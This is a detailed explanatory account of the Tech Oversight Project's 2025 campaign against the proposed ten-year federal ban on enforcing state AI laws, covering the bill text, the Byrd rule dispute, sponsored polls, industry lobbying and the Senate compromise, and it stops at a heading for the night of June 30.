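# The Tech Oversight Project's campaign against the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

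## The proposed ban on state AI laws and the group that opposed it

The Tech Oversight Project is an advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that campaigns for stricter regulation of large technology companies. In May 2025, Republicans in the US House of Representatives proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local laws that regulate artificial intelligence, as part of their budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The group campaigned against the ban, which became known as the moratorium, as did civil rights organizations, state legislators and attorneys general of both parties, and several Republican senators. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

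The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. When Congress preempts state law, it usually has a federal policy on the same subject. The 2025 proposal included no such policy, and much of the dispute was about that omission.

### The Tech Oversight Project

Critics of the technology industry launched the Tech Oversight Project in January 2022, when Congress was considering new antitrust bills. The founders planned to use the industry's own methods against it, including lobbying, advertising and polling, according to a Washington Post account reproduced in beSpacific's *Big Tech foes launch ‘campaign-style’ initiative to push for antitrust legislation*. PYMNTS's *Tech Oversight Project Push for New Antitrust Legislation* reports that Amazon spent about $18 million on lobbying in 2020 and Facebook about $20 million. Sacha Haworth, the executive director,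 said the group meant to be a "direct counterweight" to organizations that had lobbied for the status quo. Haworth had worked in Democratic politics, including at the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee and the House Majority PAC, according to InfluenceWatch, an online directory of political groups. That background was unlikely to win over the Republicans whose votes would matter in 2025.

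The group's first aims were antitrust law and control over personal data. The Tech Oversight Project's *About Us* now adds online safety and AI, and describes the work as research, rapid response and "aggressive media tactics". Much of the work concerns children's safety. By May 2023, two years before it fought the federal ban on state AI laws, the group was already asking for federal AI rules. That month it publicized a poll on the day of a Senate hearing on AI. According to The Tech Oversight Project's *News & Updates*, voters preferred, by two to one, that Congress regulate AI rather than leave it to the companies.

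The Tech Oversight Project also had a direct interest in state law. Its California branch, Tech Oversight California, has sponsored anti-deepfake and AI laws in the state, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. In 2026 the branch helped circulate a letter against a ballot measure that OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media had proposed on children's use of chatbots. The letter warned that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing protections in California law.

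Most of the Tech Oversight Project's initial funding came from the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organization of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and the advocacy arm of the Economic Security Project, a nonprofit then led by Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes. An Omidyar Network grant list shows $150,000 for the Tech Oversight Project, approved on December 1, 2023, and $400,000 for Economic Security Project Action a few days earlier. It does not indicate that any of the $400,000 went on to the group. Tax records summarized in 501c3Lookup's *Tech Oversight Project* show revenue of $1,100,580 in 2022, and those summarized in Grantable's *The Tech Oversight Project* show revenue of about $910,000 and expenses of $889,000 in 2024. These summaries do not name donors and stop before 2025, so they do not show who paid for the campaign against the moratorium. The group's whole budget for 2024 was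 less than a twentieth of what Facebook alone had spent on lobbying in 2020.

### What the moratorium would have barred

The ban first appeared on May 11, 2025, in a memorandum from the Republican staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Bracy's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*. It was a subsection of a section that gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI. The committee began debating and amending its part of the budget bill on May 13. It approved that part the next day in a 29–24 party-line vote, according to The National Law Review's *US House of Representatives Advance Unprecedented 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*.

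Before the bill reached the floor, Republicans limited the ban to systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted any provision of state law that carries a criminal penalty. A committee spokesperson told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and mattered for enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to strike the moratorium, but the House Rules Committee defeated the attempt. On May 22 the House passed the whole bill, 215 to 214. Taxes and spending had drawn far more attention than AI, so the vote is weak evidence of what most members thought about the moratorium.

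AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) preserves the House text. The provision would have barred states and localities, for ten years after enactment, from enforcing any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It would not have repealed those laws. The definition of an automated decision system was especially broad, covering any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation and so materially influences or replaces a human decision. A bank's statistical formula for scoring loan applicants would fit, even if no one called it AI.

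The exemptions were narrower than they look at first. Apart from criminal provisions, a state law escaped the ban only if it met three conditions:

- its primary purpose and effect was to ease the adoption of AI, for instance by removing legal obstacles or simplifying permits;
- it placed no substantive requirement on AI (on design, data handling or civil liability, among other things) unless federal law imposed that requirement, or a general law imposed it equally on comparable technology;
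- any fee it charged was reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable technology.

These conditions are joined by "and", so read literally, a law had to meet all of them to be exempt. An ordinary consumer protection statute would fail because its purpose is not to help AI spread. The legal scholar Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, therefore found no support in the text for the claim that it spared generally applicable laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who defended the moratorium, argued that states could still use laws against fraud and deception as long as these did not target AI specifically. A court might have reached the same result by deciding that a general fraud law does not "regulate" AI in the first place.

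An Illinois law on hiring and promotion, House Bill 3773 of 2024, shows how the test would have worked. It forbids employers to use AI in employment decisions where the effect is discriminatory, or to use zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait, and it requires them to notify employees when they use AI for such decisions. Suppose a company buys software that ranks its staff for promotion. The software is an automated decision system because its ranking influences a human decision, and it has entered interstate commerce if the vendor sells it across state lines. The Illinois law restricts how the employer may use it. None of the exemptions applies, because the law exists to prevent discrimination, its duty to notify covers AI but not a manager who ranks people by hand, and a breach is a civil rights violation, not a crime. Haykel (2025) also rated the law as likely void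 in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. On Obernolte's reading, Illinois's older and general ban on job discrimination would have survived, and an employee could still have brought a complaint under it, though she might never have learned that software had ranked her.

The moratorium's effect on other laws was less clear. Haykel thought it might void a Texas privacy law that lets people opt out of automated profiling, but probably would not affect California's rules for its own agencies' use of generative AI, which do not seem to involve interstate commerce. In *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*, the government-relations firm MultiState wrote that the moratorium would almost certainly void Colorado's broad 2024 AI law, along with rules on chatbot disclosure and on the use of AI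 to set rents.

### The case for a pause, and the missing federal rules

Before the idea reached the budget bill, Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, had proposed a moratorium in a 2024 paper as a "learning period" during which lawmakers would hold back while the technology developed. He drew on the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states and localities from taxing internet access or imposing special taxes on online commerce. Thierer said he had written none of the bill's language, though he praised it as "an ambitious approach", according to R Street's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*.

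His main concern was the cost of differing rules. A developer that sells one product nationwide has to satisfy every state's law, and where two laws conflict it may need two products. Large companies can pay for that more easily than small ones. *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that Thierer testified at a House hearing the day before the floor vote that contradictory regulation would end up "decimating little tech innovators". Even Haykel, who opposed the moratorium as drafted, accepted that preemption could in principle spare startups high compliance costs and give businesses and consumers clearer rules. Supporters often cited the number of state and local AI measures, which the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* put at about 1,000. That figure includes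 both enacted laws and pending bills, so it overstates what companies had to comply with in 2025, but it does show how quickly AI measures were accumulating.

Obernolte also argued that state legislatures had grown attached to their own privacy laws and then obstructed a federal one, and that the same would happen with AI unless Congress acted before the state laws became established. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce said that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI separately. Thierer and Kevin Frazier had written that the spread of state bills could hold the country back just as competition with China was intensifying, and INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association of internet and network companies, later welcomed the Senate's version as essential to winning "America's AI race with China". Technology companies were also lobbying for preemption.

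The European Union prevents its members from setting their own AI rules through a common AI law, but the House bill contained no such law for the United States. Omer Tene, a technology lawyer at the firm Goodwin, told IAPP that federal moratoriums are rare and have usually dealt with specific technologies that federal agencies already regulate, such as commercial drones, whereas this one covered an enormously broad technology "absent any semblance of federal regulation". Weil similarly argued that the 1998 precedent, the Internet Tax Freedom Act, removed only state power over certain taxes, while the moratorium would have suspended state measures on privacy, public safety, elections and children's mental health.

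In the week of the House vote, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, a federal law that requires platforms to remove sexual images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. It covered only a small part of what the states had taken on. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to keep her state's ELVIS Act, which protects artists' voices and likenesses from AI imitation, and said there could be no moratorium until Congress had passed a federal law on the subject. Her objection is a problem for Obernolte's argument. A ban on state laws would have removed one obstacle to a federal statute, but companies that wanted no regulation would then have had little reason to help write one during the ten years of the ban.

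### The Byrd rule and the broadband money

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Republicans did not have 60 votes for the moratorium. Budget reconciliation avoids this requirement by letting the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. However, the Byrd rule, part of the Congressional Budget Act, keeps "extraneous" matter out of such bills, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) explains. A provision must either change federal spending or revenue in a way that is not "merely incidental" to some other purpose, or be a necessary term or condition of a provision that does. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether a text complies. If a senator objects to a provision and the presiding officer upholds the objection, overturning the ruling takes 60 votes.

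Supporters of the House text relied on the $500 million for the Commerce Department's computers, arguing that state regulation could keep that money from achieving its purpose. Weil thought the link was absurd because the department did not need a decade without state AI laws to update its own systems. He pointed out that in 2021 the parliamentarian had advised against including a minimum wage increase, whose effects on the federal budget were much larger and easier to trace.

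On June 5 Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a revised version that tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund for extending internet access. A committee aide said that the Byrd rule had prompted the change, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). The new text added $500 million to BEAD for AI infrastructure and denied that money to states that enforced AI regulations. It also let the Commerce Department take back BEAD money already committed to states that did not comply, as Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) reported. The revision removed the exemption for criminal penalties.

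From then on, the procedural dispute was about which money a state could lose. The $500 million, divided evenly among the 56 states and territories in the program, comes to about $9 million each, which a state might well forgo to keep its AI laws. The whole fund comes to about $760 million each. Cruz said that only the new $500 million was at stake. On June 21 the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, cleared the provision, according to Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025). Democrats objected that the language still reached the full $42 billion. Cruz published a revised text that described the $500 million program as optional and, as Center for American Progress noted, renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause". On the night of June 25 MacDonough met with Cruz and the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell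 of Washington. Cantwell told reporters the next day that MacDonough wanted a rewrite, though Cantwell was vague about the exact request, and Cruz's office would not discuss it, according to The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in ‘big, beautiful bill’*.

The final ruling came on June 27. According to Senate Democrats, it found that the provision complied with the Byrd rule "as long as the conditions only apply to the new $500 million" (Axios, *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*, 2025). Cruz's office welcomed the decision and said that a state would have to observe the pause "if - and only if" it chose to take a share of the new money (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, *June 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2025).

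It remained unclear whether the bill's wording met that condition. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, the lawyers Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded that a court would most likely read it as covering all $42.45 billion, and the text in circulation on the afternoon of June 30 still had the same flaw. The second problem they found was that the provision was worded as a prohibition, so an AI company could probably have gone to court to block a state's AI law, or cited the moratorium as a defense if the state sued. A state that accepted the money would then have risked losing its AI laws in court as well as losing the grant.

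The Byrd rule, which many opponents had counted on, therefore changed the moratorium but did not remove it. Supporters now needed only a simple majority to pass it with the rest of the bill. Opponents needed every Democrat and four Republicans to strike it on the floor. Blackburn and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had already said they opposed it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was ready to offer the amendment himself.

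## What the group published about the ban and the lobbying behind it

On April 30, 2025, before the moratorium appeared in the budget bill, the Tech Oversight Project condemned a different part of the bill that it said would cripple the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust work. On May 12, a day after the text of the moratorium became public, the group called it a "massive handout to Big Tech" and warned that it would nullify state laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, discrimination in hiring, election deepfakes and scams (Tech Oversight Project, 2025).

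The statement named no particular law and cited no legal analysis. Haworth said it was no surprise that large technology companies wanted to stop the states, but she gave no evidence that they had asked for the provision. Her group's warning about abuse material was fair given the bill's text that day. It weakened when House Republicans exempted state provisions that carry criminal penalties, and became stronger again on June 5, when the Senate version dropped the exemption.

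A week later, the Tech Oversight Project's *Plot to Thwart State A.I. Laws Draws Condemnation From All Corners* (2025) collected criticism from elsewhere, following a quotation from Haworth with thirteen others from press reports, officials and other organizations. Many came from people the ban would have affected. California's privacy agency feared losing protections against automated profiling, and state securities regulators objected that the bill assumed they would never need to adapt their laws to AI. Josh Hawley was the only Republican member of Congress quoted. The group also quoted Gus Rossi and identified his employer, the Omidyar Network, but did not mention that the network was one of its original funders.

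Only one of the thirteen quotations contained evidence of lobbying, and it came from reporters at the news site The Lever. They wrote that OpenAI included preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, in a list of policy requests to the Trump administration, and that Meta, IBM and Google had also publicly urged it. They added that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. This shows that the companies wanted preemption, but not that any of them asked Congress for this particular ban.

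### The June newsletters and Morse's argument

In June the group followed the moratorium in its weekly newsletter, The Dispatch. *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill*, from about June 10, reported that Vice President JD Vance had hinted in a podcast that the moratorium was probably dead. It also cited a Punchbowl News report that the House Freedom Caucus, a bloc of hard-line conservatives, had asked Senate Republicans to remove the provision. Vance's hint was premature, since the parliamentarian cleared the provision less than two weeks later, but the group had told its readers to keep up the pressure until the provision was gone.

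The same issue reported that the California Senate had voted 28 to 4 to pass SB 243, which would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The moratorium would probably have kept California from enforcing such a law, though the group did not say so.

The Tech Oversight Project relied on civil rights organizations for its examples of harm. Its *Civil Rights Orgs Blast Big Tech's "Get-of-Jail-Free" Card*, from about June 17, described wrongful arrests of Black residents in Detroit after faulty facial recognition, and disabled people who lost public benefits because of flawed eligibility software. These cases involve automated decision systems, not chatbots. The group also warned that Ted Cruz planned to introduce the ban as a separate bill if the Byrd rule kept it out of the budget.

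The group's most specific legal argument was that the ban would reach state consumer protection and civil rights laws as well as laws written for AI. *The war is on for Congress’ AI law ban* (Field, 2025), published by The Verge on June 11, attributed this argument to Kyle Morse, the group's deputy executive director. Morse also said that companies in health care or housing could claim to be AI companies to escape regulation.

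The R Street Institute, the free-market think tank that had first proposed a moratorium, disagreed. It wrote in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that a general law against deceptive practices could still apply to AI if it treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. But equal treatment was only one of the conditions in the House text, so a literal reading supported Morse. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute at New York University, called the provision's scope uncertain.

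Morse was less precise about health care and housing. The ban depended on the software in use, so it could have covered landlords as well as AI companies. If a landlord screened tenants with a scoring program, the state could not have enforced rules aimed at that program, but it could still have enforced its rules on repairs or evictions. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) reports that on June 25 Cruz released a version specifying that states could still pass "tech-neutral laws" such as broader consumer protection statutes.

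### What the polls asked

On June 11 the group released a poll of 541 registered voters, conducted on June 3 and 4. None of the questions in Public Policy Polling's *National Survey Results* (2025) was about the moratorium. The closest one was whom voters "trust the most to make decisions about policy on tech issues", with AI as the example. State governments got 28%, the federal government 24% and "big tech executives" 7%, while 41% were not sure.

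The Tech Oversight Project's press release *Three-quarters of Americans see through tech CEOs’ MAGA posturing* reports that 52% trusted government over technology executives, a figure that combines the answers for federal and state government. The moratorium dispute was between the federal government and the states, and the combined figure doesn't show how voters divided between them. The separate figures don't settle this either, because they differ by four points, and the margin of error on that gap would be about six points in a random sample of this size.

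Other questions favored the answers the group wanted. Voters heard that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had changed his wardrobe and appeared on far-right podcasts, and then judged whether technology executives were sincere in their approaches to Trump. 70% thought the executives were just trying to please Trump, but the group put the figure at "three-quarters" in its headline. A question about a tax on large technology companies twice described it as making them pay their "fair share", and 72% were in favor.

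Three other polls dealt more directly with who should regulate AI. All had sponsors with a position on the subject:

- Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) gives results from 1,022 voters. The children's advocacy group, which opposed the moratorium, published them on May 29 with the polling firm Echelon Insights.
- TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) covers 2,065 registered voters. The technology trade association had the firm Morning Consult question them online on June 3 and 4, the same days as the Tech Oversight Project's poll.
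- The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* covers 763 people who voted in 2024. The institute, whose scholars had criticized the provision, surveyed them with YouGov on June 18.

| Sponsor | Question or statement | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | Including a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the budget bill | 59% opposed |
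| Common Sense Media | AI is exciting but risky, and "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines" for a decade | 81% agreed |
| TechNet | "A single national development policy" for AI, or 50 states "mandating their own" | 71% national, 29% states |
| TechNet | The same choice, after questions about China, startups and conflicting laws | 76% national, 24% states |
| Institute for Family Studies | Federal legislation "that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years" | 55% opposed, 18% in favor, 27% not sure |

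A voter could prefer a national policy and oppose the moratorium without contradiction, because the moratorium included no national policy. TechNet did not ask about a ban without a national policy. It also gave respondents no way to say they were unsure or wanted regulation at both levels. In the Common Sense Media poll, 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI.

Morning Consult posed the choice twice, and in between it told voters that states had considered more than 1,000 AI bills that year, but not that they had adopted just over 75, a figure Field obtained from the National Conference of State Legislatures. Support for a national policy rose by only five points between the two questions, so most of the industry's majority came from the choice itself and not from the arguments in between. Common Sense Media's two results differ by 22 points within a single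 poll; it is easier to agree that states should not have to "sit on the sidelines" than to take a position on a clause in a budget bill.

Of the four polls, the Institute for Family Studies' asked the question closest to the House text, and it gave no arguments for either side. Trump voters opposed the ban by more than 20 points. By June 18, however, the Senate version had tied the ban to broadband money, which the question didn't mention. The poll is still the best evidence of the four on the moratorium, and the Tech Oversight Project seems to have agreed. After the Senate vote, its *The Senate's Stunning Rebuke of the AI Moratorium* listed the institute's poll among the actions that had helped and did not mention the group's own.

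### The OpenAI Files

The group's most substantial publication in June was *The OpenAI Files* (2025), a website on how OpenAI governs itself. The group released it on June 18 with the Midas Project, another technology watchdog. The site covers four areas of concern: OpenAI's restructuring, Altman's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any profits beyond that going to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity. By 2025 OpenAI planned to remove the cap and turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose. OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control, but the two watchdogs doubted that the nonprofit's board would keep enough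 authority to hold the company to its mission. They also wrote that investors had made their funding conditional on the changes.

On safety, the report documented agreements that barred departing employees from ever criticizing OpenAI. Employees who refused to sign could lose company shares they had already earned. On conflicts of interest, the report estimated Altman's personal investments, including stakes in companies that did business with OpenAI.

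The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) puts the number of sources at over 200. Nolan's Fortune article, *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (2025), pointed out that much of the material had already appeared in the press. According to Field's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*, Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, had been collecting the material for about a year. Johnston described the work as archival and wanted readers to draw their own conclusions. Haworth was blunter, accusing Altman of having "repeatedly lied to board members". OpenAI declined to comment to The Verge. The two groups said they had received no funding or help from Elon Musk or any OpenAI competitor.

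The press release did not mention the moratorium, even though OpenAI was among the companies that had asked for preemption. It demanded that OpenAI keep the profit cap, put its mission first and accept stronger oversight. The report may have helped the campaign against the moratorium indirectly, by giving lawmakers reasons to doubt that AI companies would regulate themselves. OpenAI later restructured under formal agreements. *Sept 2026 update* (2026), from the campaign Not For Private Gain, found early signs that the nonprofit was supervising the company less closely than those agreements intended.

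### The evidence of lobbying

The Tech Oversight Project blamed the technology lobby for the moratorium throughout its campaign, but it mainly publicized evidence that others had gathered. The releases it lists from April 30 to July 1, 2025, include no investigation of lobbying for the ban. A June 10 release dealt with lobbying, but it concerned a children's safety bill in Colorado and drew on reporting by the Guardian. In April 2026, long after the vote on the moratorium, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) examined the donors to Leading the Future, an AI industry super PAC.

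The clearest evidence of what companies wanted is in the public comments they submitted in early 2025, when the Trump administration asked for input on its planned AI Action Plan. *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, published in the AI newsletter Obsolete, compares these comments. OpenAI asked for preemption together with a "purely voluntary" national framework. Google wanted a national framework for the most advanced models, and Meta wanted to override state laws that conflicted with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz asked for a federal law to preempt state restrictions on developing models.

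TechNet's proposal was the closest to the House bill, suggesting a moratorium on state laws about developing the most advanced models "until national standards are adopted". The House ban was much broader and did not depend on such standards. Amazon complained about differing state rules without explicitly requesting preemption, and Microsoft and Anthropic did not raise the subject.

On June 18 the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt the ten-year ban. The report relied partly on unnamed sources, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. The trade association INCOMPAS was lobbying on behalf of its members, including all four companies. The companies would not comment, according to AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon and more want 10 year ban on states regulating AI*, but INCOMPAS's chief executive,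 Chip Pickering, publicly defended the ban.

A week later Bloomberg Government described the ban as a top priority for Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, and reported that large numbers of industry lobbyists were pressing Congress to save it. Companies had mostly left the lobbying to trade associations. Microsoft had not asked for preemption earlier in the year, but one of its executives had now publicly warned against 50 conflicting state approaches to AI safety.

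It is less clear who first asked Congress for the ban. A technology lobbyist told the newsletter Obsolete that it was a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz, and that the larger companies wanted it too but worried that asking outright would look greedy. A political consultant told Obsolete that the provision began as a coordinated effort by companies that already faced AI bills in several states. The accounts differ on how involved the large companies were at the start. Both sources were anonymous and sided with the ban's opponents, so neither account can settle the question.

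Anthropic broke openly with the rest of the industry when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times on June 5. He proposed a federal rule requiring leading AI developers to publish how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do to reduce them. But Anthropic also belonged to TechNet, which had suggested its own moratorium. Membership in a trade association, including INCOMPAS, is therefore weak evidence of what a company wanted. Smaller companies were also divided or noncommittal. Cohere told Field that it favored a federal standard, while Perplexity said it was well placed under any rules.

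The published lobbying and donation totals are weak evidence about the moratorium. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, calculated in *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes* that eight companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, or about $320,000 for each day Congress was in session. The eight included ByteDance, which faced a law requiring it to sell TikTok, but not Amazon, which the Financial Times had named as a supporter of the ban. Another watchdog, Accountable.US, counted $144,850 in technology industry donations to Cruz and Jay Obernolte in *Cruz, Obernolte Have Accepted Major Donations from Big Tech*, but that total covers both men's entire careers in Congress.

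The amount the companies spent lobbying on the moratorium cannot be worked out from their federal disclosure reports. Lobbyists file a report every quarter that lists the issues they worked on and the parts of government they contacted, but it gives one dollar amount for everything, as AI Analytics explains. A company that reports $4 million and lists AI, taxes and children's online safety could have spent $50,000 or $3 million of it on AI. Even if a report mentioned the budget bill, the amount spent on the moratorium would be unclear, because the bill also contained large changes to taxes.

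The Tech Oversight Project's *Trump 💘 Big Tech, 📈 Big Tech’s Lobbying Blitz* republished Issue One's lobbying figures for the second quarter and listed topics beside the amounts. Meta had spent $5.8 million on issues including AI, misinformation and children's safety, and Amazon had spent $4.5 million on issues including AI and telehealth. Apple had spent $2.3 million, and the topics listed for it did not include AI.

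American Edge, a lobbying group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, told Punchbowl News that it was spending a seven-figure sum on cable and digital advertisements supporting the moratorium, according to Obsolete.

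## The coalition, the Senate deal and the 99–1 vote

In most of its joint work against the moratorium, the Tech Oversight Project supported efforts that other organizations ran. By June 17, more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking the Senate to remove the moratorium. Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Accountable Tech and Public Citizen were among the coordinators. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025) lists the Tech Oversight Project and its California branch separately, among ten supporters.

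Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, led a letter to Senate leaders from more than 140 organizations. The groups argued that tying the ban to broadband money had made it worse, because a state now risked its internet funding as well as its AI laws. Demand Progress' *Senate AI Moratorium Worse than House Version* lists the Alphabet Workers Union, the American Federation of Musicians, Mozilla and the Tech Oversight Project among the signers.

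The group also signed two letters just before the vote, on June 27 and June 30. Common Sense Media and Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, led both. The second had over 130 signers, ranging from the NAACP and Greenpeace to the Institute for Family Studies and the Center for Arizona Policy, a conservative Christian group. Many organizations signed more than one of these letters, so adding up the totals would overstate the coalition's size.

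The Tech Oversight Project had a larger part in a campaign to track senators' votes and mobilize their constituents, which Demand Progress (2025) says it launched with Encode and the group. It is the only joint action against the moratorium that a partner credits the group with helping to start. The announcement does not name the campaign or describe how it worked or how many people took part, and there is very little evidence of what it achieved. Demand Progress also says its own campaigns got more than 100,000 people to warn Congress about "reckless AI policies", but that figure covers more than the moratorium.

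### Appeals to Republicans

Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, so opponents of the moratorium needed conservative votes. On June 25 the Tech Oversight Project published a round-up of reasons conservatives disliked the moratorium. Its May round-up had quoted only one Republican member of Congress, Josh Hawley. The new one quoted evangelical leaders, the Institute for Family Studies, the conservative news site RedState, and Ron Johnson on letting the states experiment. It also cited the group's own poll, in which 54% of Trump voters thought technology executives were only trying to please Trump.

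The group relayed an argument from Mike Davis, a conservative activist, who had said on Steve Bannon's *War Room* that AI companies would be able to ignore Florida and Texas laws against censoring conservatives. His claim was at least arguable, since social media platforms use software to rank and remove posts, and the moratorium covered automated decision systems.

Under a heading about a backlash in the House Freedom Caucus, the round-up quoted only Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative from Georgia. She called the ban a "poison pill" and said she would vote against the budget bill if the Senate sent it back with the ban in it. Her threat was worth taking seriously because the House had passed the bill by a single vote in May.

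Conservatives were also running campaigns against the ban. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to the leaders of the Senate and House asking them to remove it, according to Fox News. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led that effort. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, opposed the ban, as did attorneys general of both parties. In Texas, Cruz's state, the Republican state senator Angela Paxton objected that the ban would stop Texas from enforcing AI laws it had just adopted.

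Blackburn wrote to Senate Majority Leader John Thune on June 25 with her objections, and Hawley also signed the letter, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). The Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas-based nonprofit, was preparing advertisements for conservative audiences that would feature past warnings about AI from conservative politicians, including Cruz.

Davis told the Associated Press that he had also texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral, despite pressure from Cruz and from administration officials who wanted the ban (Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025)). Trump never commented specifically on the ban in public, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025).

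The Tech Oversight Project quoted several of these conservatives but did not claim to have organized them. Its clearest formal link to conservatives was the June 30 letter, which the Institute for Family Studies also signed.

### The Cruz–Blackburn deal

On the night of Sunday, June 29, Cruz and Blackburn announced a compromise. The compromise, amendment 2602, would have barred a state from enforcing its AI laws for five years instead of ten, and only if the state accepted part of the new $500 million for AI infrastructure (Congressional Record, 2025).

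The exemptions were also wider than in the House bill. Read literally, the House text spared a law only if it was meant to help AI spread and placed no special requirements on AI. Under the compromise, meeting either condition was enough, as long as any fees were reasonable. States could also apply "generally applicable" laws to AI. The text's examples included laws on deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

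These examples covered Blackburn's main concerns, children and musicians. But a law of this kind also had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models and systems, and the text did not define such a burden.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects artists from AI imitation, shows the difficulty. The compromise would have affected the act only if Tennessee accepted the new money. The act would then have needed an exemption, because it restricts what AI systems may do. It deals with voices and likenesses, so it seems to be on the list of exemptions. However, Tennessee wrote it in response to AI, and a company selling voice-imitation software could have argued that it burdened AI far more than other technology. The organizations behind the June 30 letter thought the act would probably fail the test for this reason, and that many state laws written to deal with algorithms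 would have the same problem.

"Probably" may be too strong, because a court would have had reason not to read the burden test in a way that made the list of exemptions useless. But Tennessee would have had to win that argument in court, and the term at issue was undefined. The law firm Goodwin (2025) also noted critics' warnings that the vague wording would lead to a wave of lawsuits.

The compromise also let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds awarded" to a state that accepted the new money and then broke the conditions. The clause was not limited to the new money, so a state could still have put its original broadband grant at risk. The June 30 letter made this point and added that states with many AI laws would refuse the money. In that case, companies would still have faced different rules in different states, which the ban was supposed to prevent.

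The Tech Oversight Project (2025) responded the same day. Haworth called the compromise a "terrible deal" that "all but ensures kids will not be protected online". That claim went further than the text supports, since the compromise listed children's safety laws among its exemptions and let states turn down the money. She did not mention the burden test or the change from ten years to five. Others, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and Public Citizen, made the detailed case against the deal.

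Even so, Maria Cantwell, one of the senators leading the opposition, included the statement in *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a Senate Commerce Committee collection of criticism from more than a dozen sources. One version of the collection also quoted Bannon and Davis, who said the deal had a "semi-truck sized" loophole. By then, Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had filed an amendment to remove the whole provision.

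### The night of June 30

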